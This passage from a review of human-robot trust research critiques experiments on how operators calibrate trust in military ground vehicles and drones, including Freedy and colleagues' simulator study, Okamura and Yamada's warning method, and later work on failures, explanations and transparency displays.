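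Trust and calibration are harder to measure when the robot is more reliable, because it makes fewer errors. Even with 20 errors, an observed rate of 12 in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%. A robot that is right 95% of the time would make only about five errors in 100 reports. Researchers then need very long missions, results pooled from many people, or deliberately planted errors, which make the robot less reliable than the one they meant to study.

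### Why a trust rating of 78 is not 78% reliability

In the simulator used by Freedy and colleagues, the average trust rating for the vehicle at its lowest competence setting eventually reached 78. Even if the vehicle had also hit 78% of its targets, the match would not necessarily mean that the operators' trust was perfectly calibrated.

Reliability and trust ratings have different units. Reliability of 78% means 78 successes in 100 attempts. A trust rating of 78 is a mark on a scale whose ends each person interprets for himself, so one person's 78 may be another's 60. An operator may also give a high rating to a vehicle that fails often, because he has learnt when it will fail and can plan around it.

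The match would be arbitrary because it depends on how the scale is converted. On a scale from 1 to 7, a rating of 5.68 is 78% of the way from the lowest point to the highest. A researcher who divides 5.68 by 7 would instead report 81%, and the operator would seem more trusting even though his trust had not changed.

It is also unclear whether the rating should match the vehicle's reliability per target or per mission. Each mission had six enemies. If a vehicle has a 78% chance of hitting each enemy, and the hits are independent, it hits all six in only about 23% of missions. An operator who gives a rating of 78 might be well calibrated for single targets but badly over-trusting for whole missions.

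Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 papers on calibrating trust and found that most avoid this problem by comparing groups. If people rate their trust in a reliable system higher than in an unreliable one, the researchers conclude that trust is calibrated. Wischnewski and colleagues object that people who can tell the two systems apart may still trust the worse one far too much.

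Other researchers correlate trust with reliability as reliability changes. This method has the same weakness, because someone whose trust drops far too much after every small fault can still produce a strong correlation.

A third approach compares what people did with what they should have done. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which participants searched a set of images for dangerous vehicles and could check each image themselves or delegate it to an automated aid. Participants earned credit for both speed and accuracy, so the researchers could calculate the best number of images to delegate. In one condition, delegating 18 would count as over-trust and delegating 10 as under-trust. The actual and best numbers are both counts of images, so researchers can compare them without converting a rating into a percentage.

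Wischnewski and colleagues found a measure of this kind in 18 papers. They caution that people may delegate more simply to reduce their workload. They also found no field studies among the 96 papers, so the method is still untested on operators outside laboratory or online tasks.

### Detecting miscalibration while the mission runs

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, use people's choices to detect poor calibration as it happens. They start with three probabilities. P_auto is the chance that the machine does the task correctly, P_trust is the person's estimate of P_auto, and P_man is the chance that the person does the task correctly by hand. Ideally one would compare P_trust with P_auto, but P_trust is hard to measure. They therefore bring in the person's self-confidence, meaning his own estimate of P_man, and redefine the two errors:

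- Over-trust: P_trust is higher than self-confidence, although P_man is higher than P_auto.
- Under-trust: P_trust is lower than self-confidence, although P_man is lower than P_auto.

The first half of each definition comes from the person's choice. If he leaves the task to the machine, he presumably thinks it will do better than he would. The second half, which of them would actually do better, has to come from knowledge of the task. If he chooses the machine when he would do better by hand, the method records over-trust. The software gives a warning only if he also made the same mistake in at least one of the two previous choices, so a single mistake doesn't trigger it.

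These definitions differ slightly from the usual ones because the method detects poor choices between operator and machine, whatever their cause. Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time, the operator thinks it is right 99% of the time, and he would be right 75% of the time by hand. He overestimates the machine, but the method records no over-trust because relying on it is still the better choice. Now suppose the machine is right 50% of the time and the operator knows it. He would be right 80% of the time by hand but thinks he would be right only 40% of the time. If he relies on the machine, the method records over-trust, although his trust in the machine is accurate and his mistake is to underestimate himself.

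Okamura and Yamada ran an online experiment with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants chose between the drone's automatic inspection and looking at the image themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather, but its reliability fell to 50% when a thunderstorm began after six checkpoints. An on-screen indicator showed the drone's reliability throughout.

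The study recruited 194 people and analysed data from the 116 who reached at least 15 checkpoints. Most of the others had steered the drone away from the route. One group received no warnings, and the other four each received one type: a red triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

Without warnings, people inspected by hand 15% of the time in good weather and 22% of the time in the storm, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .28). They kept using a drone that was right half the time, even though the display showed its reliability falling. With the written message, manual inspection rose from 17% to 63%. The other warnings had smaller effects.

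Okamura and Yamada also calculated *d′*, but theirs measures how well the person and drone together distinguished roads with potholes from roads without them. In the storm, *d′* was 0.92 with the written message and 0.38 without warnings (adjusted p = .04). The share of correct inspections was 72% with the message and 60% without warnings, but the five groups did not differ reliably on that measure (p = .18).

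The deadline may also explain why the group without warnings kept relying on the drone. Participants had 510 seconds to inspect 22 checkpoints. Okamura and Yamada expected each checkpoint to take 10 seconds to reach, plus 10 seconds for an automatic inspection or 15 for a manual one. Inspecting all 22 manually would therefore take 550 seconds, which is over the limit. Participants had time to inspect about 14 of them manually, many more than they did, but some may have chosen the drone to save time. Okamura and Yamada reply that participants who saw a warning switched to manual inspection even though it took longer.

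They also suggest allowing for such motives by multiplying P_man by a factor γ. A γ below 1 represents a reason to avoid doing the task by hand, such as other work. If P_man is 0.8 and P_auto is 0.5, any γ below 0.625 makes relying on the machine the better choice, and the method would no longer count that reliance as over-trust. γ could be well below 1 for a squad leader with a busy radio, but someone would have to estimate it.

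*Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) reports a second experiment, which also tested under-trust. The 70 participants had a 20-minute limit and all finished, in about nine minutes on average, so time pressure was a less likely explanation. Beforehand, 32 other people did all the inspections by hand and were right 83% of the time in good weather and 79% in bad. This gave a better estimate of P_man than the earlier experiment, whose figures came only from people who had chosen to inspect by hand.

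Each participant inspected 24 checkpoints in three blocks of eight, and the weather changed between blocks. The drone was right 88% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad. Half the groups received the written message whenever the method detected over-trust or under-trust.

| Weather | Warnings | Manual inspections in each block |
|---|---|---|
| Good, bad, good | No | 23%, 28%, 26% |
| Good, bad, good | Yes | 19%, 50%, 22% |
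| Bad, good, bad | No | 46%, 32%, 63% |
| Bad, good, bad | Yes | 45%, 22%, 71% |

People who received warnings changed their behaviour reliably every time the weather changed. Of the groups without warnings, the one that began in good weather barely reacted to the storm, but the one that began in bad weather adjusted when the storm returned, so some people can recalibrate unaided. In that last block its *d′* was 0.67, close to the 0.73 of the group with warnings. The groups were small, with 14 to 21 people each.

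Neither experiment reports trust ratings, so it isn't clear that the warnings changed anyone's trust. Participants who had just been told that their choice might be a bad idea could have pressed the other button next time without any change in trust. Researchers could test this by removing the warnings and seeing whether people still chose well when the weather next changed.

Using the method with a real UGV would require continually updated estimates of P_auto and P_man. Okamura and Yamada knew P_auto because they had set it. For real systems, they propose calculating it from models of the sensors and algorithms, and estimating P_man from the task and conditions or from practice runs. A soldier's practice runs on a dry range in daylight, however, would poorly predict how well he can drive the vehicle through rubble at night.

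## An experiment with a ground vehicle of varying competence

Freedy and colleagues used their reconnaissance simulator to study how trust changes when the same person works with a good, a middling and a poor UGV. Trust in the poor one rose from 58 to 78 over five missions, on a scale that appears to run to 100, although the vehicle never improved. The experiment was small, the paper misprints some of its statistics, and the rise has at least three plausible explanations.

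### Fifteen missions

Eight men and four women aged 18 to 25 took part. Freedy and colleagues describe them only as young adults, most with several years of gaming experience. Each trained for about an hour and a half with a manual, and learnt to recognise the signs that a vehicle was failing to target or fire properly.

The participant controlled the UGV for a reconnaissance platoon that needed a safe route. He or she moved it to a checkpoint, where it was supposed to target and shoot six attacking enemies one after another, and then to a second checkpoint. One monitor showed a map, another showed the view from the vehicle's camera, and a third showed the vehicle's status and messages from the experimenter. The participant could drive the vehicle by hand with a joystick and pedals.

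The researchers set the vehicle's competence at targeting and firing to low, medium or high. They don't give a hit rate for any setting, but they report that at the low setting the vehicle almost always missed unless the participant stepped in. If the vehicle failed to target an enemy, the participant could select one by hand or turn the vehicle to face it. If its shots missed, the participant could drive it closer. The researchers told participants to step in only to save time.

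Each participant completed five missions at each setting, with the enemies in new places each time. A mission lasted 10 to 15 minutes, so the 15 missions took at least two and a half hours. After each mission, participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task felt. They also rated their trust in the vehicle and their self-confidence on a scale adapted from Lee and Moray. Freedy and colleagues do not report the self-confidence results, which would have helped to explain the trust ratings.

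### Trust rose only for the worst vehicle

Trust in the medium- and high-competence vehicles stayed at about 85 and 90. Only trust in the low-competence vehicle rose much, and its final rating of 78 was still below the other two. So the participants' final ratings still matched the order of the vehicles' competence.

The low-competence missions also became shorter, after a first one that took participants much longer than missions with the better vehicles. The average time they needed to kill an enemy fell too. Freedy and colleagues think that participants learnt to drive the vehicle closer before letting it shoot. Workload started high and fell to about the level of the other two conditions. Merely resigning themselves to a bad vehicle might have lowered participants' workload, but it would not have given them a reason to finish sooner.

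Participants hardly improved with the medium vehicle, and their trust in it fell slightly. Freedy and colleagues conclude that operators compensate for a vehicle's weakness only if they can clearly tell how competent it is. This is harder to do with a vehicle that sometimes misses than with one that nearly always misses.

That may be right, but participants also had less time to save by learning the medium vehicle's faults, because its missions were already much shorter than the low-competence vehicle's on the first trial. The trust ratings have a similar limit. If the scale ends at 100, a rating of 90 cannot rise by 20 points as a rating of 58 can. To test the explanation properly, the researchers would have needed two vehicles with the same hit rate, one that missed in a recognisable pattern and one that missed at random.

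### Could operators predict what it would do?

About halfway through each mission, participants answered a question about the situation. The method, Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, divides awareness into perceiving what is there (Level 1), understanding what it means (Level 2) and projecting what will happen next (Level 3).

Participants got better at a Level 1 question with practice. They answered it correctly about 60% of the time on the first trial, 80% on the fourth and 75% on the fifth. On a Level 3 question, they were right about 85% of the time with the medium- and high-competence vehicles but about 60% with the low-competence one. Freedy and colleagues attribute the difference to the low-competence vehicle's firing, which they call less consistent and therefore less predictable.

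This fits poorly with their explanation of the mission times, that the same vehicle was easy to adjust to because its behaviour was distinct. The questions they asked make the conflict worse. Only one of the published questions, whether the UGV will kill more enemies in the next minute, is plainly about the future. It has two possible answers, so a guess would be right half the time, and 60% is not much better.

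Both accounts may be right. A participant could know that the vehicle tends to miss at long range and still be unable to say whether it will kill anyone in the next minute, since that also depends on how soon he drives it closer. The 60% is also an average over all five missions, and Freedy and colleagues do not break the Level 3 answers down by mission. Participants could therefore have learnt to predict the vehicle, improving from, say, 45% on the first mission to 75% on the last.

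The awareness results have another weakness. Overall awareness did not differ significantly between the conditions, and differences emerged only when the researchers analysed the 11 listed questions separately. Even if competence had no effect on any of them, 11 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result about 43% of the time. The Level 3 difference was in the direction the researchers had predicted, which gives it some support, but they also note that many of the questions showed no effect.

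### Meeting the worst vehicle first

Participants used the three competence settings in different orders. Those who started with the low-competence vehicle later drove the medium- and high-competence vehicles manually more than those who started with the high-competence vehicle. Freedy and colleagues conclude that an early bad experience made operators insensitive to later improvements. Israelsen classes this as a framing effect, in which what people see first affects how they judge what follows.

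Conversely, participants who began with the low-competence vehicle drove it by hand less than those who came to it later. Together, the results suggest that people who started with the worst vehicle varied their manual driving less from one vehicle to the next. In Lee and See's terms, their reliance had poorer resolution. They may have settled on a way of working during the first five missions and kept to it.

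This need not involve trust, since someone who had learnt early to drive closer might have kept doing so with a good vehicle because driving closer had worked before. Freedy and colleagues also do not mention whether they told participants when the setting changed. A participant who didn't know that he now had a better vehicle would have needed several missions to find out, and more if he kept taking over.

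Practice is another complication, because participants who began with the low-competence vehicle were novices while using it. If the settings came in blocks, as the analysis implies, the others had completed at least five missions before they used it, and may have driven it more by hand because they had become better drivers.

Freedy and colleagues sensibly recommend training operators on a vehicle similar to the one they will use. But the experiment supports this advice only if less manual driving is better, and with the low-competence vehicle, manual driving made the shots hit. Mission times for each order would show whether the people who drove less also did worse. The recommendation is also hard to follow when a vehicle's competence changes with the ground and the weather.

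A later experiment found a similar effect among machines working side by side. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes a study led by James Walliser in which people supervised four drones that identified targets automatically. In one condition, one drone was 70% reliable and the other three were always right. Participants who knew about the faulty drone trusted the three sound ones less, and checked their work more often, than people whose four drones were all sound. The researchers call this a system-wide trust effect. The published degrees of freedom imply 161 participants, so the evidence is far stronger than 12 people can provide, although it concerns distrust spreading between machines used together, not from one week's machine to the next.

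The order effect in the 2007 experiment was measured in very small groups. Dividing 12 people evenly among the six possible orders of three settings puts two in each, so only four began with the low-competence vehicle. If one of those four happened to love driving, that person could have raised the group's average considerably.

### The printed statistics

Freedy and colleagues report four of their main results as F(1,8). An F value compares the differences between conditions with the unexplained variation in the data. The numbers in brackets are its degrees of freedom. Roughly, the first is the number of independent differences being tested, and the second reflects how much data is left to estimate the unexplained variation.

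With 1 and 8 degrees of freedom, F has to reach 5.32 to be significant at the 5% level. None of the four does.

| Result | Printed F(1,8) | Printed p | Actual p for F(1,8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 4.68 | < .001 | about .06 |
| Workload | 4.90 | < .001 | about .06 |
| Mission time | 3.83 | < .05 | about .09 |
| Time to kill an enemy | 3.68 | < .05 | about .09 |

The degrees of freedom are probably misprinted. The researchers wanted to know whether ratings and times changed differently over the five trials at the three settings. This is an interaction between a factor with three levels and one with five, so it has (3 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 8 degrees of freedom, which belongs in the first position, not the second. With 12 people in six orders, the second number should be 8 × (12 − 6) = 48.

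The 5% threshold for F(8,48) is about 2.1, and all four results are well above it. The threshold for p < .001 is about 4.0, which falls between the two results printed as p < .001 and the two printed as p < .05, and this fits the misprint theory.

The paper reports the order effect as F(1,10) = 8.68, p < .05. An interaction between six orders and three settings would have 10 and 12 degrees of freedom, so the paper could have made the same error again. The result is significant with either pair of degrees of freedom.

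Some doubt remains even with the misprint corrected. Using 48 degrees of freedom assumes that the difference between two conditions varies from person to person by about the same amount, whichever two are compared. Repeated ratings often break this assumption, because someone's ratings on neighbouring trials tend to be more alike than ratings several trials apart. Statisticians correct for this by reducing both degrees of freedom, but Freedy and colleagues mention no such correction. The most severe standard correction would reduce them to 1 and 6 and raise the threshold to 5.99, which none of the four results would reach. That correction is usually too severe, but nobody can work out the right one without the original ratings.

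A significant interaction means that trust changed differently at the three settings, but it doesn't test whether the rise from 58 to 78 was significant. Freedy and colleagues report no separate test of the low-competence ratings, no standard deviations and no individual scores. An average rise of 20 points could mean that everyone's trust rose by 20, or that four people's rose by 60 and the other eight's stayed the same.

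### What did the operators come to trust?

Freedy and colleagues explain the result by arguing that operators came to trust the vehicle to make its usual mistakes. On this view, trust includes an expectation about how well the vehicle will perform, so an operator who knows that it will miss can rely on it to miss. Israelsen accepts this account and compares it with an earlier finding by Muir and Moray, but notes that their study had only six participants and calls its results on competence and predictability questionable.

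The explanation stretches Lee and See's definition of trust, because a vehicle that reliably misses does little for the operator's goals, even if he can plan around its faults. The Level 3 result is a more serious problem, because participants did little better than chance when asked to predict this supposedly predictable vehicle's next action. Predictability also can't have been the main influence on the ratings, because the medium-competence vehicle scored 85 even though Freedy and colleagues consider it the hardest to figure out.

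Another possibility is that participants rated the team instead of the vehicle. By the fifth mission they knew how to get results from it, finished sooner and found the work easier. After a successful mission, they may well have given the vehicle some of the credit for their own driving. Trust rose at the setting where mission times fell and did not rise with the medium vehicle, where times hardly changed, which supports this explanation. But average trust, mission time and workload changing together over five trials is only weak evidence of a connection. The evidence would be much stronger if the participants whose times fell most had also raised their ratings most.

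Alternatively, participants may have come to over-trust the vehicle. Its competence was fixed, so if trust of 58 was about right at the start, 78 was too high at the end. Their behavior is evidence against this, because operators who over-trusted the vehicle would let it miss without stepping in, and their missions would get longer. These participants apparently took over in good time, though they could still have thought too highly of the vehicle.

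It is also possible that the initial rating of 58 was too low. Eight of the 12 participants had probably just worked with a better vehicle, and disappointment may have lowered their first ratings of the low-competence one. Part of the rise would then have corrected those low ratings and improved calibration. Because a trust rating is not a hit rate, the ratings alone do not show whether trust was moving towards the right level or away from it.

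A few more measurements would help to separate the explanations.

| Measurement | If operators trusted it to fail predictably | If they rated the team | If they over-trusted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of how many of the six enemies the vehicle will hit unaided | Low and accurate | Low and accurate | Too high |
| Separate trust ratings for the vehicle alone and for operator and vehicle together | The vehicle's rating rises | Only the joint rating rises | The vehicle's rating rises |
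| Overrides over the five missions | As many as before, and sooner | As many as before, and sooner | Fewer, and later |
| Trust in a vehicle with the same hit rate that misses at random | Does not rise | Rises if driving closer still works | Rises |

The researchers may already have had the data for the third row, because participants had to report every target override. The forecast would have added one question per mission. It is the most useful of the four for detecting over-trust, because it predicts something the researchers can count.

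From the published evidence, the most likely explanation seems to be that participants were rating the team. This accounts for the falling times and workload and, unlike the authors' explanation, does not require participants to predict the vehicle's behavior well. But all three explanations could be partly true, and different participants may have had different reasons.

### What has happened since

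A direct repeat of the experiment, with the same three settings and more people, is hard to find. In the abstract of their companion paper, Freedy and colleagues mention "two initial experiments" in the same simulator. These are probably the 12-person experiment and the one-person study behind the chart of overrides and expected loss, so the companion paper should not count as independent support.

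The group soon moved on to people controlling several vehicles at once. Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, propose a mission in which one operator works with two ground vehicles and a surveillance helicopter to clear bombs from a convoy's route. They planned to add blocked roads, lost communications and mechanical failures. The paper reports no results. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, ran two experiments with a simulated reconnaissance mission, in which automation adapted to help an operator with a heavy workload. They studied change detection, situation awareness and mental workload, so their work follows up the 2007 experiment's other results more than its result on trust.

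Other experiments have shown that trust changes with a robot's performance. Israelsen describes an experiment by Desai and colleagues in which operators using a robot to search a building for victims changed how much autonomy they gave it when its reliability changed. Robinette and Wagner (2015), in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, found that trust fell significantly after a robot failed just once at guiding people.

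Trust can fall after one failure and still rise over five missions. Freedy and colleagues took their first ratings after the first mission, when participants had already watched the low-competence vehicle miss repeatedly. Trust may have dropped sharply during that mission and then partly recovered. They report no rating from before the mission, which would have shown whether this happened.

De Visser has returned to the early work at least once. In a 2023 paper, de Visser and colleagues write that trust in unmanned vehicles "increased with experience even though the robot made many mistakes". They no longer mention trusting the robot to make those mistakes, and they do not say whether the increase was justified. For this finding, they cite a conference paper from 2006, a year before the published account of the 12-person experiment, so they may have had an earlier analysis in mind.

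The same 2023 paper summarises a model from *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020). In this model, teammates predict how trustworthy the other will be, work together, and revise the prediction when it turns out wrong. The model could support part of the 2007 explanation. An operator who expects the vehicle to miss at long range has no new reason to lower his trust when it does. That would explain why trust stopped falling, but for it to rise by 20 points, something must also have gone better than the operator expected. In the 2007 experiment, the obvious candidate is the mission itself, which participants had learnt to finish faster by doing more of the work.

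## Failures, explanations and the recovery of trust in virtual missions

Freedy and colleagues asked about trust only after each mission. Later experimenters divided their missions into stages and asked at each one, so they could compare an operator's trust before a failure, straight after it, and once the vehicle was working again. An operator whose trust returns to its old level is probably right if someone has fixed the fault, but over-trusts the vehicle if it is likely to fail again.

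### A breakdown and the phases after it

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory sponsored an experiment, published in 2022, in which 22 teams of three people carried out reconnaissance missions in the video game *Minecraft*. Two members of each team controlled one simulated robotic combat vehicle each, and the third coordinated them. Experimenters simulated the vehicles' autonomy, a method known as Wizard of Oz, by shadowing the controls, alerting the operator to possible infantry and zooming in on them. The operators were 22 years old on average, and only two people reported any military experience.

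Each team completed two missions, each with three phases of 12 to 16 minutes. In phase 3, one vehicle could no longer move, and the other had to go to it for repairs. In phase 6, one vehicle could see only three game blocks ahead, and the other had to lead it to the extraction point. After every phase, the 44 vehicle operators rated on a seven-point scale how far they could rely on their own vehicle, the other operator, the coordinator and the team as a whole. The table shows the average of the published ratings for the two operator roles.

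| Trust in | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 (breakdown) | Phase 4 | Phase 5 | Phase 6 (poor vision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own vehicle | 6.4 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Other operator | 6.2 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Whole team | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.7 |

Trust in the vehicle fell by one point after the breakdown. It was still lower than trust in the human partners after phase 4 but had returned to its earlier level after phase 5. Trust in the team did not change reliably over the six phases (p = .11). The operators evidently didn't blame their colleagues for a mechanical fault or conclude that the team could no longer do its job.

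The smaller dip in phase 6 is less certain. The researchers count it as support for their prediction that breakdowns lower trust, but the gap between the vehicle and the human partners was not significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. They suggest that the fault damaged trust less because the vehicle could still finish the mission.

The breakdown also seems to have lowered trust in vehicles that had not broken down. In 18 of the 22 teams, the vehicle that stopped in phase 3 belonged to the operator called Blue 2. Yet Blue 1, whose vehicle usually went to the rescue, lost more trust in his own vehicle (6.14 to 4.95) than Blue 2 did in his (6.45 to 5.64). The researchers conclude that only Blue 1 lost trust, and suggest that having to make the detour lowered his opinion of the vehicles in general. Their analysis gives little support for such a sharp distinction, because Blue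 2's trust also fell and they found no reliable difference between the roles in how the ratings changed over the phases.

Trust recovered as the vehicles went on working, although nobody apologised for the breakdown or otherwise tried to restore the operators' trust. Renewed performance seems to explain the recovery, but practice or a fresh start may also have contributed. The experiment had no teams whose vehicles never broke down, and a short break and a new mission came between phases 3 and 4.

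It's also unclear whether the operators should have trusted the vehicle as much as before. A vehicle with a one-in-five chance of breaking down in any phase would still get through the next two without trouble 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so the two good phases that restored the ratings were weak evidence that the vehicle had become dependable.

### A poor robot beside a good one

If Blue 1 did rate a sound vehicle lower because another had failed, one bad robot can reduce trust in another. Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, tested this with 329 people, most of them in their early twenties. Each participant watched 60 five-second video clips from each of two simulated ground vehicles searching an office building, and decided whether each clip showed a terrorist, an unconscious civilian, a bomb or an empty room. Except in a control group, an automated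 adviser recommended an answer for each clip, which the participant could accept or ignore.

Each adviser was right either 95% or 75% of the time. In a preliminary experiment with one video feed, people without an adviser had been right about 82% of the time, so the better advisers outperformed a typical participant and the poorer ones did worse. Some participants had two good advisers, some two poor ones, and some one of each. Ross told some participants that the advisers were two robots of the same type, others that they were two robots of different types, and the rest that they were two students who had done the task before. A computer program actually made all the recommendations.

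Afterwards, participants rated their trust in each adviser from 1 to 9. The table shows trust in the 95% reliable adviser when paired with an equally good partner and with a poor one.

| What participants thought the advisers were | Good partner | Poor partner | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots of different types | 7.34 | 6.64 | .04 |
| Robots of the same type | 7.21 | 6.63 | .13 |
| People | 6.65 | 7.21 | .16 |

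Ross had expected a poor robot to do most harm to the reputation of an identical one, a natural guess because identical machines may well share faults. The drop was significant only for robots of different types, but the two drops, 0.70 and 0.58, are too similar to be good evidence that the robots' type mattered. When participants believed the advisers were people, the better one gained slightly from the comparison, although chance could explain that.

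Working beside a better adviser may have raised trust in the poor one, whose average trust rating was 6.03 in that pairing and 5.59 beside another poor adviser. Participants with one of each could still tell the two apart, and rated the better adviser 6.84. But their ratings of the two were closer together than the ratings from people who had met only one kind, which is a loss of resolution in Lee and See's sense. The vehicles here worked side by side, unlike in the 2007 reconnaissance experiment, where people carried habits from one vehicle to the next.

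Participants' behavior changed very little. They agreed with the better adviser on 85% of clips when its partner was good and on 83% when its partner was poor. The difference is statistically significant, but over 60 clips it amounts to about one decision. Agreement also overstates reliance, because someone who ignored a 95% reliable adviser and was right 82% of the time would still agree with it on about 78% of clips if the two made their mistakes independently.

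### The errors people notice

People can lose trust over an error only if they notice it. To find out which errors people would notice, Ross first had 65 other students judge the clips without help. A clip counted as easy if at least three-quarters of them identified what was in it, and as hard if between a quarter and a half did. An adviser's mistake on an easy clip was therefore obvious.

Ross then looked at how often participants agreed with an adviser's next recommendation, which was always correct. They agreed least often after an obvious mistake, more often after a mistake on a moderately difficult clip, and most often after a mistake on a hard clip. The differences were large, but they come only from the 75% reliable advisers, because a programming error had kept the more reliable advisers from making mistakes on hard clips. The comparison also depends on the next clip being about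 equally difficult after each kind of mistake.

False alarms damaged trust more than misses did. After an adviser had reported something that wasn't there, participants agreed with its next correct recommendation 80% of the time, compared with 95% after it had missed something. A likely reason is that participants who also overlooked a bomb didn't know the adviser had missed it, while a report of a terrorist in an empty room was easier to recognize as wrong.

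Participants punished obvious mistakes more severely when they thought a person had made them. Ross had predicted the opposite, on the theory that people expect machines to be perfect and do not forgive them when they aren't.

This reaction is a mistake on a clip where the recommendation is correct, but relying less on an adviser that is wrong a quarter of the time is sensible in the long run for someone who would be right more often alone. Unnoticed errors are a worse problem for calibration. An operator will lose trust sooner in a UGV that errs in clear daylight than in one that errs just as often in smoke, where the operator most needs its help and is least able to check it. Ross measured only the next recommendation, so nobody knows whether the loss of trust lasted for one clip or twenty.

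### When the robot leaves the planned route

Operators can also lose trust in a robot that has done nothing wrong. A UGV that leaves the agreed route may have found a better one, but the turn can look like a fault to the soldier following it. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) studied this with 82 people, mostly students, who followed a four-legged robot through a virtual military mission. Participants had to reach a drop zone before a helicopter arrived with supplies, and on the way they counted red and blue barrels that stood for possible bombs.

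On a training run, the robot kept to the planned route and crossed a river by a bridge. On the mission, it left the route early, where the participant couldn't see the river. For half the participants, the robot did this silently. For the other half, it gave spoken updates throughout and said it had found a faster route because the river had dried up.

At the end, half the participants read on the screen that the riverbed was indeed dry and that they had arrived two minutes early, while the other half read that quicksand had blocked the way and the mission had failed. The simulation paused four times during the mission so that participants could rate the robot from 1 to 7 on each of 11 statements about its ability, benevolence and integrity.

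Average trust fell from 5.1 before the turn to 4.6 after it because trust in the silent robot dropped, while trust in the robot that explained itself stayed stable. The gap between the two groups was 1.2 points straight after the turn. It narrowed to 1.0 just before the result and 0.8 after it, but remained significant. Participants who received explanations reported no more workload than the others and counted the barrels just as accurately.

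The result of the mission affected trust even more. Participants who succeeded ended up trusting the robot 1.6 points more than those who failed. Kox and colleagues had expected an explanation to reduce the trust lost after a failure, but found no sign that it did (p = .45). Failure lowered trust by about as much whether or not the robot had explained its turn. Success restored much of the trust lost when the robot had not explained its turn.

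Only the robot that explained itself could talk, so people may have trusted it because it spoke, whatever it said. Kox and colleagues reply that the spoken updates made no difference on the training run, when everything went to plan. That is fair evidence against a general liking for talking robots, but any remark at the moment of the turn might still have reassured people. A robot that announced only "right turn" as it made the turn would have tested this.

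This experiment provides no evidence that the explanation improved calibration. The robot gave the same explanation to people who were about to succeed and people who were about to fail. The explanation was wrong for the second group, because the river had not fully dried up, but they trusted it just as readily until they read about the quicksand. An explanation can calibrate trust only if it gives the listener some way to tell a good decision from a bad one. For example, the robot could have said when it last saw the riverbed or how confident it was that the crossing was safe.

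The explanation was still useful, because a soldier who sees a robot leave its route for no apparent reason may take over and undo a good decision. By preventing that loss of trust, an explanation prevents under-trust if the robot's detours are usually sound, but produces over-trust if they are often mistaken. Kox and colleagues tested only one detour, so they could not measure how often the robot was right. Their participants also had to stay close to the robot, so they could not show distrust by going to the bridge.

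It is equally hard to say how much trust should have changed after the result. The robot made the same choice in both versions, but people tend to judge a decision by its result, even when the result was due to luck. Kox and colleagues call this outcome bias. The quicksand was partly bad luck, but it also showed that the robot had misjudged the river, and a sensible soldier would take that into account at the next river.

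### Showing the operator more

A display can give the operator a fuller picture all the time instead of explaining one surprising decision. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested three displays for monitoring a small UGV that travels with an infantry squad. Forty-five college students took part, 15 with each display.

The plainest display showed the UGV's position and four green, yellow or red icons for its sensors, battery, mechanical condition and communications. The middle display added map zones where shelling, jamming or rough ground might hinder the vehicle, and zones where fire support, clear communications or smooth ground might help it. The fullest display also showed the forecast state of the icons at the end of the route and which zones were uncertain.

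These additions follow a transparency model that Chen and others proposed in 2014. Its three levels are what the robot is doing, why it is doing it, and what it expects to happen. The additions match the second level only loosely because the simulated UGV followed a fixed path and made no choices that a display could explain. The zones explained what was happening to the vehicle more than why it took its route.

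Participants watched six scenarios and answered questions about them as they went. They filled in a version of the Jian scale and Schaefer's 14-item scale before and after the experiment.

| | Status only | Status and zones | Status, zones and forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian score, before and after | 54.6, 52.7 | 57.2, 60.7 | 61.5, 60.1 |
| Schaefer score, before and after | 65.6, 65.3 | 75.3, 79.0 | 73.8, 73.0 |
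| "Which resources are currently green?" | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| "Which resources were last reduced?" | 79% | 87% | 76% |
| "Why were the resources reduced?" | 31% | 86% | 79% |

Trust rose only with the middle display. On the Jian scale, the change in trust differed between the three groups, though barely (p = .045), and no two groups differed significantly from each other. On Schaefer's scale, the change did not differ reliably (p = .68). Before the experiment began, the groups with the plainest and fullest displays were already 6.9 points apart on the Jian scale, which is more than the largest change in any group (3.5 points).

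The comprehension results are weaker than they look. The last row shows a large difference, but the plainest display didn't show why a resource had fallen, so its users could hardly have known. Boyce and colleagues left such questions out when they compared all three groups. On the four questions they kept, the groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76%. A combined test of the four found a difference (p = .014), but follow-up tests did not identify where it lay. A combined test found no difference between the middle and fullest displays (p = .98).

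The forecasts may have added nothing because people did not use them. When asked which parts of the display they had used or found useful, 12 of the 15 people with the fullest display named the current status icons, and none named the forecast or the marks for uncertainty. They had relied on information that the plainest display also offered. Boyce and colleagues suggest that people trusted the middle display most because it showed only what they felt they needed.

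The paper describes its experiment as better suited to be a pilot, which seems right with 15 people per display. But adding people would not solve the problem with calibration. The UGV was equally reliable in every condition, so the results cannot show whether the middle group's extra 3.5 points of trust were warranted. Finding out would require testing each display with both a reliable and an unreliable vehicle. A display that improves calibration would widen the gap in trust between the two vehicles, while one that merely looks reassuring would raise trust in both.

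### Repairing trust and lowering it

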